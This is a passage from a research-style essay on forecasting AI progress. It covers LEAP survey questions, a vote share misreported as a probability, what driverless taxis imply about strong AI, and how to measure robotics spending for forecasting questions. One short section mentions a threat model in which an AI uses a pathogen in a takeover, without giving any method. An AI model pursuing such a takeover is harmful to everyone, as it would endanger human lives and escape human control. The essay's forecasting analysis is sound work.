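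An outside authority's rules can also affect the answer more than the event itself does. LEAP asked whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, and left it to the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise a solution. Mayland found that the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a correct proof published in 2026 would come too late to count by the end of 2027. He put the chance for that date at 2%.

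Another method is to ask forecasters how their panel will describe the world in, say, 2030, then score their predictions against a later vote by the panel. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a related technique, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's judgements on subjects that are hard to score objectively. A vote of several hundred people depends less on one eccentric judge than a council of three does. But it still measures opinion, and if the whole panel makes the same mistake, the forecasters who predicted it score best.

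LEAP's broadest question about AI is to be settled by a panel's vote in 2030. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for that year, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and forecasters had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one. Driverless taxis appear in all three. In the slow scenario, no car has reached level 5. In the moderate one, level 5 taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, they also drive off-road and are 99.9% safer than cars with human drivers. Each scenario also covers science, novels, software and household robots, so a panellist may have to choose between a scenario that fits the progress in taxis and one that fits the progress in science.

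### How a vote share became a probability

The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues instead wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A share of votes is different from a probability. A candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Two invented forecasters show what the mistake hides. One gives rapid progress a probability of 20%. She expects 85% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so anyway if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share, if the institute scores squared errors, is the average:

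0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%

The other forecaster is certain that progress will not be rapid, but he expects a quarter of the panel to be easily impressed, so he also answers 25%. Nobody can tell from the answers that her probability of rapid progress is 20% and his is zero.

Readers caught the error in November 2025, in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Yarrow Bouchard first objected that the institute had left out the words "best matching", since the panel has to choose the closest of three scenarios even if none fits well. Bouchard then noticed that the answers didn't seem to be probabilities, and a writer using the name titotal argued the point with the institute. The institute corrected the paper and the announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

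Correcting the description could not fix the answers. The scenarios take up more than two pages, and a respondent could easily have forgotten the exact question by the end and given a probability instead. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had done so. The 23% is probably a mixture of the two quantities, in unknown proportions. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the paper's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and that this question has little effect on them. He is right about the paper as a whole, but the 23% was its most direct figure on how fast experts expect AI to advance.

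The institute wanted a question it could score, and in 2030 people might well disagree about which scenario had come true. It could have had a question to score and also learned what each expert believed by asking separately for the probability of rapid progress and the probability that most of the panel would choose "rapid". Its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, came closer to this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A vote can settle that question, although a forecaster who distrusts the panel's judgement would still give a different probability for AGI itself.

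## What does driverless-taxi deployment say about strong AI?

If ten American cities have a proper driverless taxi service by the end of 2028, whether that means strong AI is any closer depends mainly on how hard driving is compared with other human work, and on how much the technology for the two has in common. People who think AGI is far away have often pointed to the slow progress of driverless cars. The cars have improved a great deal since 2023, but AI has improved faster at work that most people would have thought harder.

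### The test-case argument

*AI safety forecasting questions* treats level 5 cars as a "test case", on the grounds that if nobody can build them, probably nobody can build a world-destroying AI either. Driverless taxis don't pass this test because they are only level 4.

The argument depends on the assumption that any AI dangerous enough to destroy the world could drive. That may be false, because an AI could help design a pathogen without being able to drive. The same list includes the question of when it will be possible to make a pathogen that would kill more than 70% of people, because an AI might use one in a takeover.

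### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on driving

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten probabilities.

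Driving bears mostly on two of the essay's ten estimates: whether anyone will invent the necessary algorithms (60%), and whether AI will learn skills faster than people do (40%). The essay called self-driving AI "child's play" compared to AGI. Insects and baby animals can move around without hitting things, and people have taught orangutans, rats and goldfish to drive in a limited way. Yet engineers had struggled with driverless cars for decades. The essay lists 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when the cars would arrive, and marks 27 as too optimistic. Seven of those 27 came from Tesla's chief executive.

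Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blamed part of the delay on how slow and expensive it is to practice driving. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played 44 million games in nine hours, because a computer can play a game and work out who won quickly and cheaply. A car company has to send fleets onto real roads, which takes years and billions of dollars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought many important jobs are more like driving than chess in this respect.

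Some of the evidence Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited has since reversed. They argued that the companies building driverless cars and their investors were best placed to judge the technology, and many of them were giving up. Waymo was worth $30 billion at the time, but by February 2026 investors valued it at more than four times as much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also wrote that Waymo had not reached human-level performance. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a talk by the head of the company's machine-learning platform, reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers have over the same distance, depending on the type of crash. The figures cover more than 170 million miles up to December 2025. The cars may still cost more to run than human drivers do, since the division of Alphabet that contains Waymo loses billions of dollars a year.

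How much should this change the 0.4%? If driverless cars had convinced Allyn-Feuer and Sanders that both the algorithms and the fast learning were certain, their answer would have been:

0.4% / (0.6 × 0.4) = 1.7%

They discuss driving at length in their argument about algorithms, but their low overall probability depends more on the other steps, especially the 16% chance they gave to AI becoming cheap enough to run.

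### Sanders's thresholds

In the discussion under the essay, Christiano, who had just lost his own bets on driverless taxis, asked the two of them to forecast human-level driving and explain how it related to their forecast of AGI. He wrote that if they expected human-level driving within ten years, the difficulty of driving was poor evidence against AGI in twenty years.

Sanders replied with five possible outcomes and how he would react to each:

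| Outcome | Effect on Sanders's forecast of AGI |
|---|---|
| Most cars and trucks still need drivers in 2043 | Much lower |
| Driverless taxis still struggle with crowded car parks and rare situations in 2030 | Lower |
| Driverless taxis are widespread in the United States by 2030, but they are rare worldwide and few people own driverless cars | No change |
| By 2030 the cars are better than people on many measures of driving, not just crashes | Higher |
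| By 2030 the cars quickly learn to drive in places with new signs and rules, and spread fast across all countries | Much higher |

These are proper signposts because Sanders said in advance what each would mean. The third row is the most surprising. He gives wide American service by 2030 a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it would barely change his estimate. Most news about driverless taxis is about new American cities, which he had already allowed for.

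Crash rates alone don't meet the criterion in the fourth row, because a company can lower them by driving slowly or avoiding difficult routes. Waymo's safety figures therefore aren't enough to meet it.

The first row has a timing problem. Americans own about 290 million cars and trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing half of them takes about nine years. If strong AI arrived in 2036 and every new vehicle drove itself from then on, most vehicles on American roads in 2043 would still need a driver, unless someone found a cheap way to convert the old ones.

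The last row is the most useful, since learning new rules quickly is closer to general intelligence than driving well on familiar streets is. Waymo seems to be opening new cities faster. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that it began admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone there could ride. San Antonio, where the service started in February, opened to everyone on the same day. But the difference could also come from having more cars available, and all three cities have much the same signs and traffic laws as the ones Waymo already served. London and Tokyo, where Waymo is testing, will be harder because people there drive on the left.

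### Moravec's paradox

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took animals' ability to find their way around as a sign that driving is easy. The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and they feel easy because our brains are so good at them. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are bad at it, so a machine may need much less to match us at it.

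Christiano applied this to driving, which relies on perception and quick reactions, and thought it could easily be as hard to automate as engineering or science. He also denied that this was an excuse invented after driverless cars fell behind schedule, since the idea that perception is easy and science is hard had lost favor well before 2016.

Moravec's paradox is a rough generalisation, and it doesn't predict which of two particular jobs AI will be able to do first. Besides seeing and steering, driving also requires understanding a police officer's gestures and guessing whether a child is about to chase a ball into the road. But the main reason for assuming that AI must master driving early is that nearly every adult can learn it, and the paradox removes that reason.

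### Driving needs unusual reliability

Christiano also doubted that other jobs require as much reliability as driving. Most driving is easy, and the important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard moments. Programmers can test their code before anyone uses it and discard what fails, while drivers must make a series of quick decisions with no chance to check them.

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance estimated that human drivers make one fatal decision in ten billion, based on about one US traffic death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions a mile. Vance compared this with text-generation models at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, which were about 99.997% reliable, failing about once in 33,000 attempts. The comparison overstates human reliability because it counts only fatal mistakes, but the standard for driving is still extremely high.

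It also means a good demonstration proves little. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. A passenger has a 99.5% chance of completing a five-mile trip without one. But if a company gave half a million of those trips a week, its cars would make about 2,500 dangerous mistakes.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on driving AI from 2017 to 2022, rode in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He remembers the ride as basically perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. In a 2025 interview he described what followed as a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90% reliability to 99%, then from 99% to 99.9%, and so on, takes about as much work as the one before.

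Karpathy thinks that serious software has the same problem, because one mistake can expose the personal records of millions of people. Christiano is probably right about work that somebody can check easily before anyone relies on it. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. An AI that fails 999 times and succeeds once has still proved the theorem. For jobs such as surgery, where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, the history of driverless cars may be a better guide.

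### The computer has to fit in the car

A driverless car has to react in a fraction of a second using a computer it carries, which limits the size of its model. A chatbot is less constrained, because it can run on as many data-centre chips as its owner will pay for and its users will wait a few seconds for an answer. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the largest versions of the company's driving models are too big to run in its vehicles, so it uses them to train smaller ones.

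Electricity use also limits how much computing a car can carry. A chip that draws 36 watts, about what Tesla's driving chip used in 2023, takes less than 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery over ten hours. A hundred times as much computing on similar chips would take about two-thirds of the battery, but ten times as much would take only 6.5%. A company could also put a very expensive computer in a few test cars if it expected them to drive far better. Small computers are therefore unlikely to fully explain the delay in deploying driverless taxis.

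Christiano also argued that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could not learn much from seeing driverless cars fail, because their own estimates should have led them to expect failure whatever happened to AI in general. They had estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. By Christiano's reading, their numbers implied less than a 15% chance that anyone could match a brain by 2043 with only 10¹⁷. If driving takes a tenth of the brain, the equivalent figure for driving is 10¹⁶, and he thought the computers in driverless cars managed about 10¹⁴.

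The argument also works in reverse. If cars can drive as well as people with so little computing power, then reproducing human abilities may take much less of it than the comparison with brains suggests, and strong AI should look closer. Sanders called this an excellent argument but resisted the conclusion. He replied that the cars of 2023 had taken far longer to learn than teenagers do and still did some things badly, including driving on unmapped routes, handling heavy snow and responding to a firefighter waving them past a burning car. His reply is weaker now but not yet wrong, since in late 2026 Waymo still maps each area before operating there and is only now facing a snowy winter with paying passengers.

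Christiano also thought the two of them had counted the same failure as evidence several times. They took the slow progress of driverless cars to show that the algorithms were poor and that learning was slow, while also believing that existing computers were too weak. Any one of these could explain the delay, so once a forecaster accepts one, the delay gives her much less reason to believe the others.

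### Causes that have little to do with AI

Permits, liability, capital and the supply of cars also affect how many cities have driverless taxis. When a human driver causes a crash, the driver and an insurer usually deal with the consequences, but a driverless taxi company is responsible for its whole fleet. A single crash in San Francisco was enough to ruin Cruise. A company with excellent software may therefore expand cautiously, and more slowly than a company with worse software but patient investors and few state rules to follow.

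Both possibilities push the likelihood ratio towards 1. The first makes widespread driverless taxis less likely if strong AI is coming, and the second makes them more likely if it isn't. A forecaster can recover some of the lost information by finding out why a service grew or stalled. She learns more about AI if Waymo has permission, cars and customers in a city but can't cope with the snow than if it stays out because the law forbids driverless cars.

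### Do better general models make better drivers?

Progress in one kind of AI is better evidence about another if they share technology. Waymo (2024) described a research model called EMMA, which used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to plan a car's path directly from its sensor data. The design that Waymo described in 2025 uses Gemini more cautiously. It has two parts that interpret the scene:

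- A fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers.
- A slower part, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lanes may be clear, but this part can suggest turning around.

Another component uses both of these to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Separate software in the car then checks the plan. Tsui presented the same basic design in 2026.

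General AI also helps Waymo's cars practise. The simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced in February adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos, so Waymo can use it to simulate tornadoes, an elephant in the road and other things its fleet has never encountered. Simulation weakens but doesn't remove Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's point about the cost of practice. Simulated mistakes are cheap and hurt nobody, but Waymo wrote in 2025 that no amount of simulation can replace the experience its cars get from driving themselves on real roads.

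The connection between Waymo's taxis and Google's Gemini is less important than it looks. In August 2026, passengers in Waymo's new Ojai vans got a Gemini assistant that can change the temperature or talk about local monuments. The assistant works entirely independently of the driving system, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026).

Tesla and the British company Wayve rely on end-to-end learning, in which engineers train one neural network to turn camera images into driving decisions instead of writing separate rules for each step. Tesla moved its city driving to this approach with version 12 of its software in 2024, and Wayve has worked on it since 2017. But a network trained only on driving may have learned nothing useful for other work. Its success would be evidence that training large networks on a lot of data works for physical tasks, which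 is weaker evidence of strong AI than a single model that can both drive and do other work.

So far, general AI has visibly helped driving more than driving has helped general AI. Better general models should lead to better taxis once engineers have shrunk and tested the models and persuaded regulators, but taxis can also improve for other reasons. Waymo was already giving the public driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini, and it hasn't quantified how much Gemini improves the driving. To the extent that taxis do depend on general models, they are a lagging indicator of progress in those models, which can be tested directly.

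### Which came first?

By late 2026, AI had proved famous open conjectures and was writing most of the code at leading AI laboratories. But Waymo's driverless taxis covered parts of 15 American cities, and nobody was selling a level 5 car. So AI did not have to be able to drive everywhere before it could do research mathematics.

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of human-level driving within ten years at perhaps 80%, but thought it reasonably likely that AI would transform technology before then. He argued that if physical tasks turned out to be exceptionally hard, AI would probably automate research first, and that research would then help automate physical work.

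The order looks different if we compare limited achievements. Driverless taxis were carrying the public in one metropolitan area years before AI proved a famous theorem. They also work with nobody in the car, whereas engineers still direct and review much of the code that AI writes. Cars could drive themselves on well-mapped streets early on, but they still can't drive anywhere in any weather. "Self-driving" can mean either ability, which is partly why both sides have cited the same cars.

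Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main comparison still holds. They said driving was easy compared with AGI, by which they meant AI that does nearly all valuable work at the same cost as human workers, and no such AI exists. Proving theorems and writing code are only part of that work. If strong AI includes physical work, it has to be able to drive, since millions of people drive for a living. A persistent failure to build cars that can handle snow, unfamiliar towns and roadworks would then be good evidence that strong AI had not arrived.

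Even if strong AI must be able to drive, it could exist for years before companies had built enough cars and won enough permits to use it everywhere. If strong AI means mental work only, it could arrive before any car can drive itself through a blizzard, so the lack of such cars would be no reason to think it was far away.

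## How can robotics spending be measured and made into a question?

In January 2026 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association, put the annual market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. A few weeks later, Waymo announced that it had raised almost as much, $16 billion, from investors in a single round. Whether a measure of robotics spending would include Waymo depends on whether it counts driverless cars as robots.

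"Robotics spending" can refer to at least five flows of money: purchases of industrial robots, purchases of service and household robots, investors' purchases of shares in robotics companies, companies' spending on their own research, and government subsidies for research and purchases. The IFR surveys the companies that sell both kinds of robots, and commercial databases such as Crunchbase and PitchBook record investors' deals.

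| Money spent on | Best source | Latest figure | What it includes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | IFR | $16.7 billion, evidently for 2024 | The robots, apparently without software or peripherals | About a year |
| Service and household robots | IFR | Almost 250,000 professional and 34.2 million household robots in 2025, with no dollar total | Sales by a sample of 238 suppliers | Nine months |
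| Shares in robotics companies | Crunchbase or PitchBook | Depends on which companies count | Funding rounds | Days, though some deals appear much later |
| Companies' own research | Annual accounts | No total | Often combines robots with other products | A few months |
| Government programmes | Budgets and plans | No total | Grants, but often not tax breaks or cheap loans | Varies |

Adding investment and purchases together would count some money twice. If investors put $100 million into a company that then spent $20 million of it on warehouse robots, that $20 million would appear in both figures.

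### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Such a robot is typically a factory arm that welds, lifts or assembles things. The definition leaves out driverless taxis and robot vacuum cleaners.

Nearly all suppliers report their sales to the IFR, directly or through national associations, according to the IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robots*. That makes the number of robots fairly reliable. The dollar value is less direct because the IFR calculates the market value and average price for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea, and estimates the world total from those. These five countries installed 80% of the robots in 2024, so the value of the other 20% is extrapolated.

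The January announcement didn't say which year the $16.7 billion was for. It was evidently 2024, because the latest edition of the IFR's statistics at the time, Müller's *World Robotics 2025* (2025), covers market values from 2019 to 2024. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* dated the figure to 2025. A forecaster who copied this mistake would think that reaching $25 billion in 2028 required growth of 14.4% a year, when 10.6% is enough.

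The 2026 edition came out in September. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Müller's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) had forecast 575,000. The IFR now expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7.7% a year from 2025.

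These free figures are all robot counts. The full report costs €1,550, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2026* (2026). People who don't buy it may have to wait until January 2027 for the 2025 market value, since the IFR announced the previous two values in January.

### More robots for the same money

The January 2025 figure, in the IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025*, was $16.5 billion, also a record. But the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) had already reported $16.5 billion for 2018. Over those six years, the number of robots sold rose a good deal and the money barely changed:

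| | 2018 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed | 422,271 | 542,076 | +28% |
| Market value | $16.5 billion | $16.7 billion | +1% |
| Average price | $39,100 | $30,800 | −21% |

American consumer prices rose by about 25% in the same period, so after inflation the world spent nearly a fifth less on industrial robots in 2024 than in 2018. Someone who watched only the dollar figure would have missed most of the growth in automation.

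An average price can fall because each model gets cheaper or because buyers switch to cheaper models. Both probably happened as more of the market moved to China, where local makers tend to charge less. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world's total, and that Chinese companies supplied 55% of them. However, installations in China grew by 27% that year for foreign suppliers and 15% for Chinese ones, so the average price may not keep falling as quickly.

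China's large share also makes the total sensitive to exchange rates. The IFR gives the world total in dollars, but Chinese factories mostly pay in yuan. If China accounts for half of the market's value, a 10% fall in the yuan against the dollar would reduce the world total by 5%, even if factories bought the same number of robots at the same local prices.

### Revised figures

In April 2019, the IFR's *Summary* (2019) gave a preliminary figure of 384,000 robots shipped in 2018, an increase of 1%. By September the figure was 422,000 and the increase was 6%. The answer to a question about whether 2018 shipments had reached 400,000 would therefore have been no in April and yes in September.

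Some revisions are small. The IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 38,000 for the United States in 2025, which the September report revised to almost 38,500. The most confusing recent change is in robot density, the number of industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Müller gave a world average of 177 for 2024. In November 2026, according to the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), the average had "risen to" 152. The IFR must have changed its data or its method, since 152 can't be a rise from 177. A forecaster who had bet on a density above 180 would have lost even though density rose.

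A question about robotics spending should specify whether the first published figure or the latest one decides the answer. For a question about growth, the figures for both years should come from the same edition of the source.

### Service, household and humanoid robots

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, usually outside a production line. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the IFR announcement carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 moved goods around warehouses and other workplaces. Robots that guide visitors or let people attend remotely made up most of the second-largest group, and cleaning robots came third. Sales of surgical robots, which the IFR counts separately, rose 57% to 8,400.

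Household robots outnumbered all of these, with sales of 34.2 million. A combined count of household and professional robots would be 99% household robots, and a surgical robot would count the same as a vacuum cleaner. Adding up dollar sales would be better, but the International Federation of Robotics' announcement has no dollar total for 2025. The federation did publish one for 2018, putting sales of service robots at $12.9 billion.

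Comparing the old and new figures would be a mistake anyway. Tsuda's *President's Report* (2019) says that companies sold more than 271,000 professional service robots in 2018, for $9.2 billion. That is more robots than in 2025, even though the IFR reported strong growth for several years in between. This is because the IFR counts sales by a sample of suppliers that changes every year and doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. It strongly discourages comparing editions. Its 24% growth rate for 2025 is more useful, because the figures for both years come from the same edition.

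Renting also complicates measurement. Many companies now pay a regular fee to use a robot, and in the United States this is already the main way of paying for professional service robots. The fees are spread over several years, so spending on a robot can continue after the year it arrives.

The IFR also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots sold in 2025 for commercial and professional work. "Full-size" means taller than 140 cm, which excludes the G1, a popular humanoid about 130 cm tall from the Chinese company Unitree. The count also leaves out robots for research and entertainment, so a count with a broader definition could be much higher and still be correct.

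### Investment in robotics companies

The IFR doesn't count investment, so anyone who wants a figure for robotics companies, or for makers of humanoids, has to add up funding rounds from a database. The result depends on several choices, most importantly whether to include driverless cars. Waymo's $16 billion would dominate almost any total for robotics in 2026. Even without driverless cars, one very large round could make a year look like a boom for the whole industry.

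Companies also announce funding before they receive it. In September 2025, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced that investors had committed more than $1 billion. Commitments can depend on later milestones, and investors may pay in stages. American companies that raise money privately often have to file a notice with the securities regulator showing the value of the securities they have sold so far, but much of the world has no equivalent. A question about money actually paid would be more meaningful but very hard to settle.

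Investment totals also depend on which types of deal are included. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute, has two totals for investment in AI during 2025. Private investment was $344.7 billion, while corporate investment, which also includes mergers, acquisitions and minority stakes, was $581.7 billion. An acquisition usually pays a company's previous owners and may give the company nothing to spend on research.

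Market research firms publish totals for robotics spending, but outsiders can't easily check them. A Stratview Research headline puts the industrial robotics market at $23.0 billion in 2025, but directly below, the firm gives that figure for 2024 and $25.4 billion for 2025. Both figures are far above the IFR's, perhaps because Stratview includes software or installation costs. A forecasting question needs a source whose contents everyone can agree on.

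### Research budgets and government money

Neither of these has a usable world total. Listed companies report how much they spend on research, but Tesla and Amazon, for example, don't report separate totals for robots. If Tesla moved a thousand engineers from cars to humanoids, its reported research spending might not change.

Government support is hard to add up because much of it isn't a payment for robotics. The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that puts robotics at the centre of Chinese industry, but priorities in a plan don't translate directly into yearly spending. Müller says tax deductions have helped companies modernise in Italy and the United Kingdom. The cost of a deduction depends on how many companies use it, and the deduction may cover machines other than robots.

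These sums could be large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and warns that private investment figures therefore probably understate China's total. The estimate covers all of AI, so it can't be used as a figure for robots.

### LEAP's question about AI investment

The LEAP panel also has a question about private investment in AI, which is a useful model for one about robotics. Forecasters had to predict what the website Our World in Data would report for 2030. The starting figure was $130 billion in 2024, and the experts' median forecast for 2030 was $260 billion. The yearly growth rate this implies is:

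growth rate = (later figure / earlier figure)^(1/years) − 1 = (260/130)^(1/6) − 1 = 12.2%

The question uses figures from Our World in Data, which takes them from the AI Index, publishes them for free and explains what they count. The figures cover deals such as venture capital and private equity, but exclude listed companies, companies' internal research and capital spending, and public money. Our World in Data also warns that single large deals can cause spikes.

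The amounts are in 2021 dollars. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the AI Index's private investment figure rose 127.5% in 2025, to $344.7 billion. This implies a 2024 figure of about $151.5 billion, or $131 billion in 2021 dollars, which matches LEAP's starting figure. In 2021 dollars, the 2025 figure is about $290 billion.

So investment passed the median forecast for 2030 in the first year after the baseline. The experts could still be right, because the question is about the level in 2030. Investment would have to fall by about 2% a year from 2025 to reach $260 billion in 2030, and a slump could easily take it lower.

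A question that named only "Our World in Data" as its source could still have more than one answer. The site now has a second series, *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which uses data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Another, *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), covers only part of the industry. The site might also switch from 2021 dollars to 2025 dollars, which would raise every figure by about 19% without any new investment.

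### A question about purchases

The IFR's market value for industrial robots is the only worldwide dollar figure for purchases that is regular, recent and from a source with access to the suppliers. The forecaster asks about 2028, four years after the latest known value, and then compares several thresholds.

The last column of the table shows what the average robot would have to cost if the IFR's forecasts of installations are right. Those forecasts imply that about 752,000 robots will be installed in 2028, assuming steady growth between 2026 and 2029.

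| Market value in 2028 | Growth needed per year | Average price needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 4.6% | $26,600 |
| $25 billion | 10.6% | $33,200 |
| $30 billion | 15.8% | $39,900 |

The average price in 2024 was $30,800. If it kept falling at the rate of the previous six years, about 3.9% a year, it would be roughly $26,300 in 2028 and the market would be worth just under $20 billion. A market of $25 billion would therefore mean that factories were buying many more robots than the IFR expects, or that prices had stopped falling. She chooses $25 billion because she wants to detect a change in the trend:

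**Will the world's industrial robot installations in 2028 be worth at least $25 billion?** The answer is yes if the IFR's first published estimate of their worldwide market value is $25.0 billion or more, in current US dollars and rounded as the IFR rounds it. The estimate may come from the *World Robotics* report due in September 2029 or from a free announcement, but it must be clearly labelled as being for 2028. Later revisions don't count. If the IFR has changed its definition of an industrial robot but also gives a figure under the 2026 definition, the question uses that figure. If the IFR has published no value for 2028 by 31 March 2030, the value is calculated by multiplying its number of installations in 2028 by the average price in the latest year for which it has published both a number and a value. If it hasn't published the number of installations in 2028 either, three judges with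 no financial interest in the answer, named when the question opens, decide by majority before 30 June 2030.

The threshold is in current dollars because the IFR reports its figures in current dollars. If inflation is 2.5% a year, real growth of about 7.9% a year would be enough to reach it.

A companion question could be whether factories will install at least 800,000 robots in 2028, which would require growth of about 10% a year from 2025. Comparing the two answers would show whether a change in spending came from the number of robots or from their price.

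### A question about investment

A dollar threshold works badly for investment in robotics companies, because databases disagree about the starting figure and keep adding deals from past years. A ratio avoids this problem. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a question about average yearly spending on training AI between 2024 and 2040 as a multiple of the 2023 amount. That question relies on a council's estimate, but for robotics a single database can supply both figures.

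The forecaster wants to know whether investors are putting more money into robotics generally, so she leaves out each year's largest fundraiser to limit the effect of very large rounds. Suppose robotics companies raised $10 billion in 2025, including $1 billion by the largest fundraiser, and $20 billion in 2029, including $6 billion by the largest. Total investment would have doubled, but without the largest fundraiser in each year, it would have risen by 56%, from $9 billion to $14 billion. Leaving out the largest fundraiser will hide a real change if one company comes to dominate the industry.

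**Will investors put at least twice as much money into robotics companies in 2029 as in 2025?** Each year's total covers equity funding rounds that Crunchbase dates to that year, for private companies that it labels "Robotics" but not "Autonomous Vehicles". It excludes debt, grants, acquisitions, stock-market listings, rounds of undisclosed size and the company that raised the most that year. Both years' data are downloaded on 1 July 2030, and the totals are converted to 2025 dollars with the US consumer price index. The answer is yes if the 2029 total is at least twice the 2025 total. If Crunchbase no longer offers the data or either label, PitchBook's closest categories are used for both years, with the same exclusions. If PitchBook can't supply the data, three judges chosen as in the question about purchases decide by majority before 31 December 2030.

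Robotics spending would have to grow 18.9% a year after inflation to double in four years. Over the same period, it would have to grow 10.7% a year to reach 1.5 times its starting level and 31.6% a year to triple. Doubling is not an extreme threshold, since private investment in AI as a whole more than doubled in 2025 alone.

By July 2030, Crunchbase will have had four and a half years to find deals from 2025 but only six months to find those from 2029, which makes a yes slightly less likely. The forecaster could give both years the same delay by using a copy of the 2025 data saved in July 2026, but Crunchbase may have changed which companies it labels as robotics after that copy was saved. She prefers to download both years' data together, because late additions are mostly small deals, while one relabelled company could change the total by a billion dollars.

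## What would rising robotics spending say about strong AI?

If investors put twice as much money into robotics companies in 2029 as in 2025, whether strong AI looked closer would depend on their reasons. They might expect robot software to get much better, they might be responding to repeat orders from companies that found robots save money, or they might be following a fashion. The total invested would not show which reason was the right one.

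### Three explanations for a rise

Funding for humanoid robots grew about sixfold between 2018 and 2025, from $0.7 billion to $4.3 billion, according to a Bank of America estimate reported by Fortune (2026). That is about 30% a year.

The case for better software rests on a change in how companies develop robots. Engineers used to program a robot for one job, but many companies now start with a robot foundation model, a large neural network that learns from broad data, and then adapt it to a task. The same approach worked for language. Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, says robotics is in its "GPT-2.5 moment", with the equivalent of ChatGPT still to come. Venture capitalists have a reason to promote start-ups, but this firm also concedes that robots are not yet ready for reliable, general use.

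Satisfied robot customers are fairly weak evidence of strong AI, because a machine that unloads trucks can be worth its price even if it can do nothing else. Sales can also rise because robots have become cheaper or wages have gone up.

Robotics spending also shows signs of following fashion. The roboticist Brooks sees the same theme in the two most hyped ideas, that chatbots will replace office workers and that humanoids will replace manual workers. He thinks making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. The Robot Report (2026) describes 2025 as a year of record funding rounds but also of falling sales and closures. Investors valued the humanoid maker Figure at $39 billion.

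The cause of a rise in robotics spending matters. In a hypothetical example, the forecaster again starts with a 30% probability of strong AI within ten years and assumes that the rise has only one cause.

| What she learns | Probability if strong AI is coming | Probability if it is not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rose, cause unknown | 0.75 | 0.50 | 39% |
| It rose because investors expect better software | 0.30 | 0.10 | 56% |
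| It rose because robots now pay | 0.20 | 0.15 | 36% |
| It rose because of fashion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30% |

The last row treats fashions as equally likely in both worlds. That is debatable, since real progress in chatbots probably helped start the current enthusiasm for robots.

### What would tell them apart?

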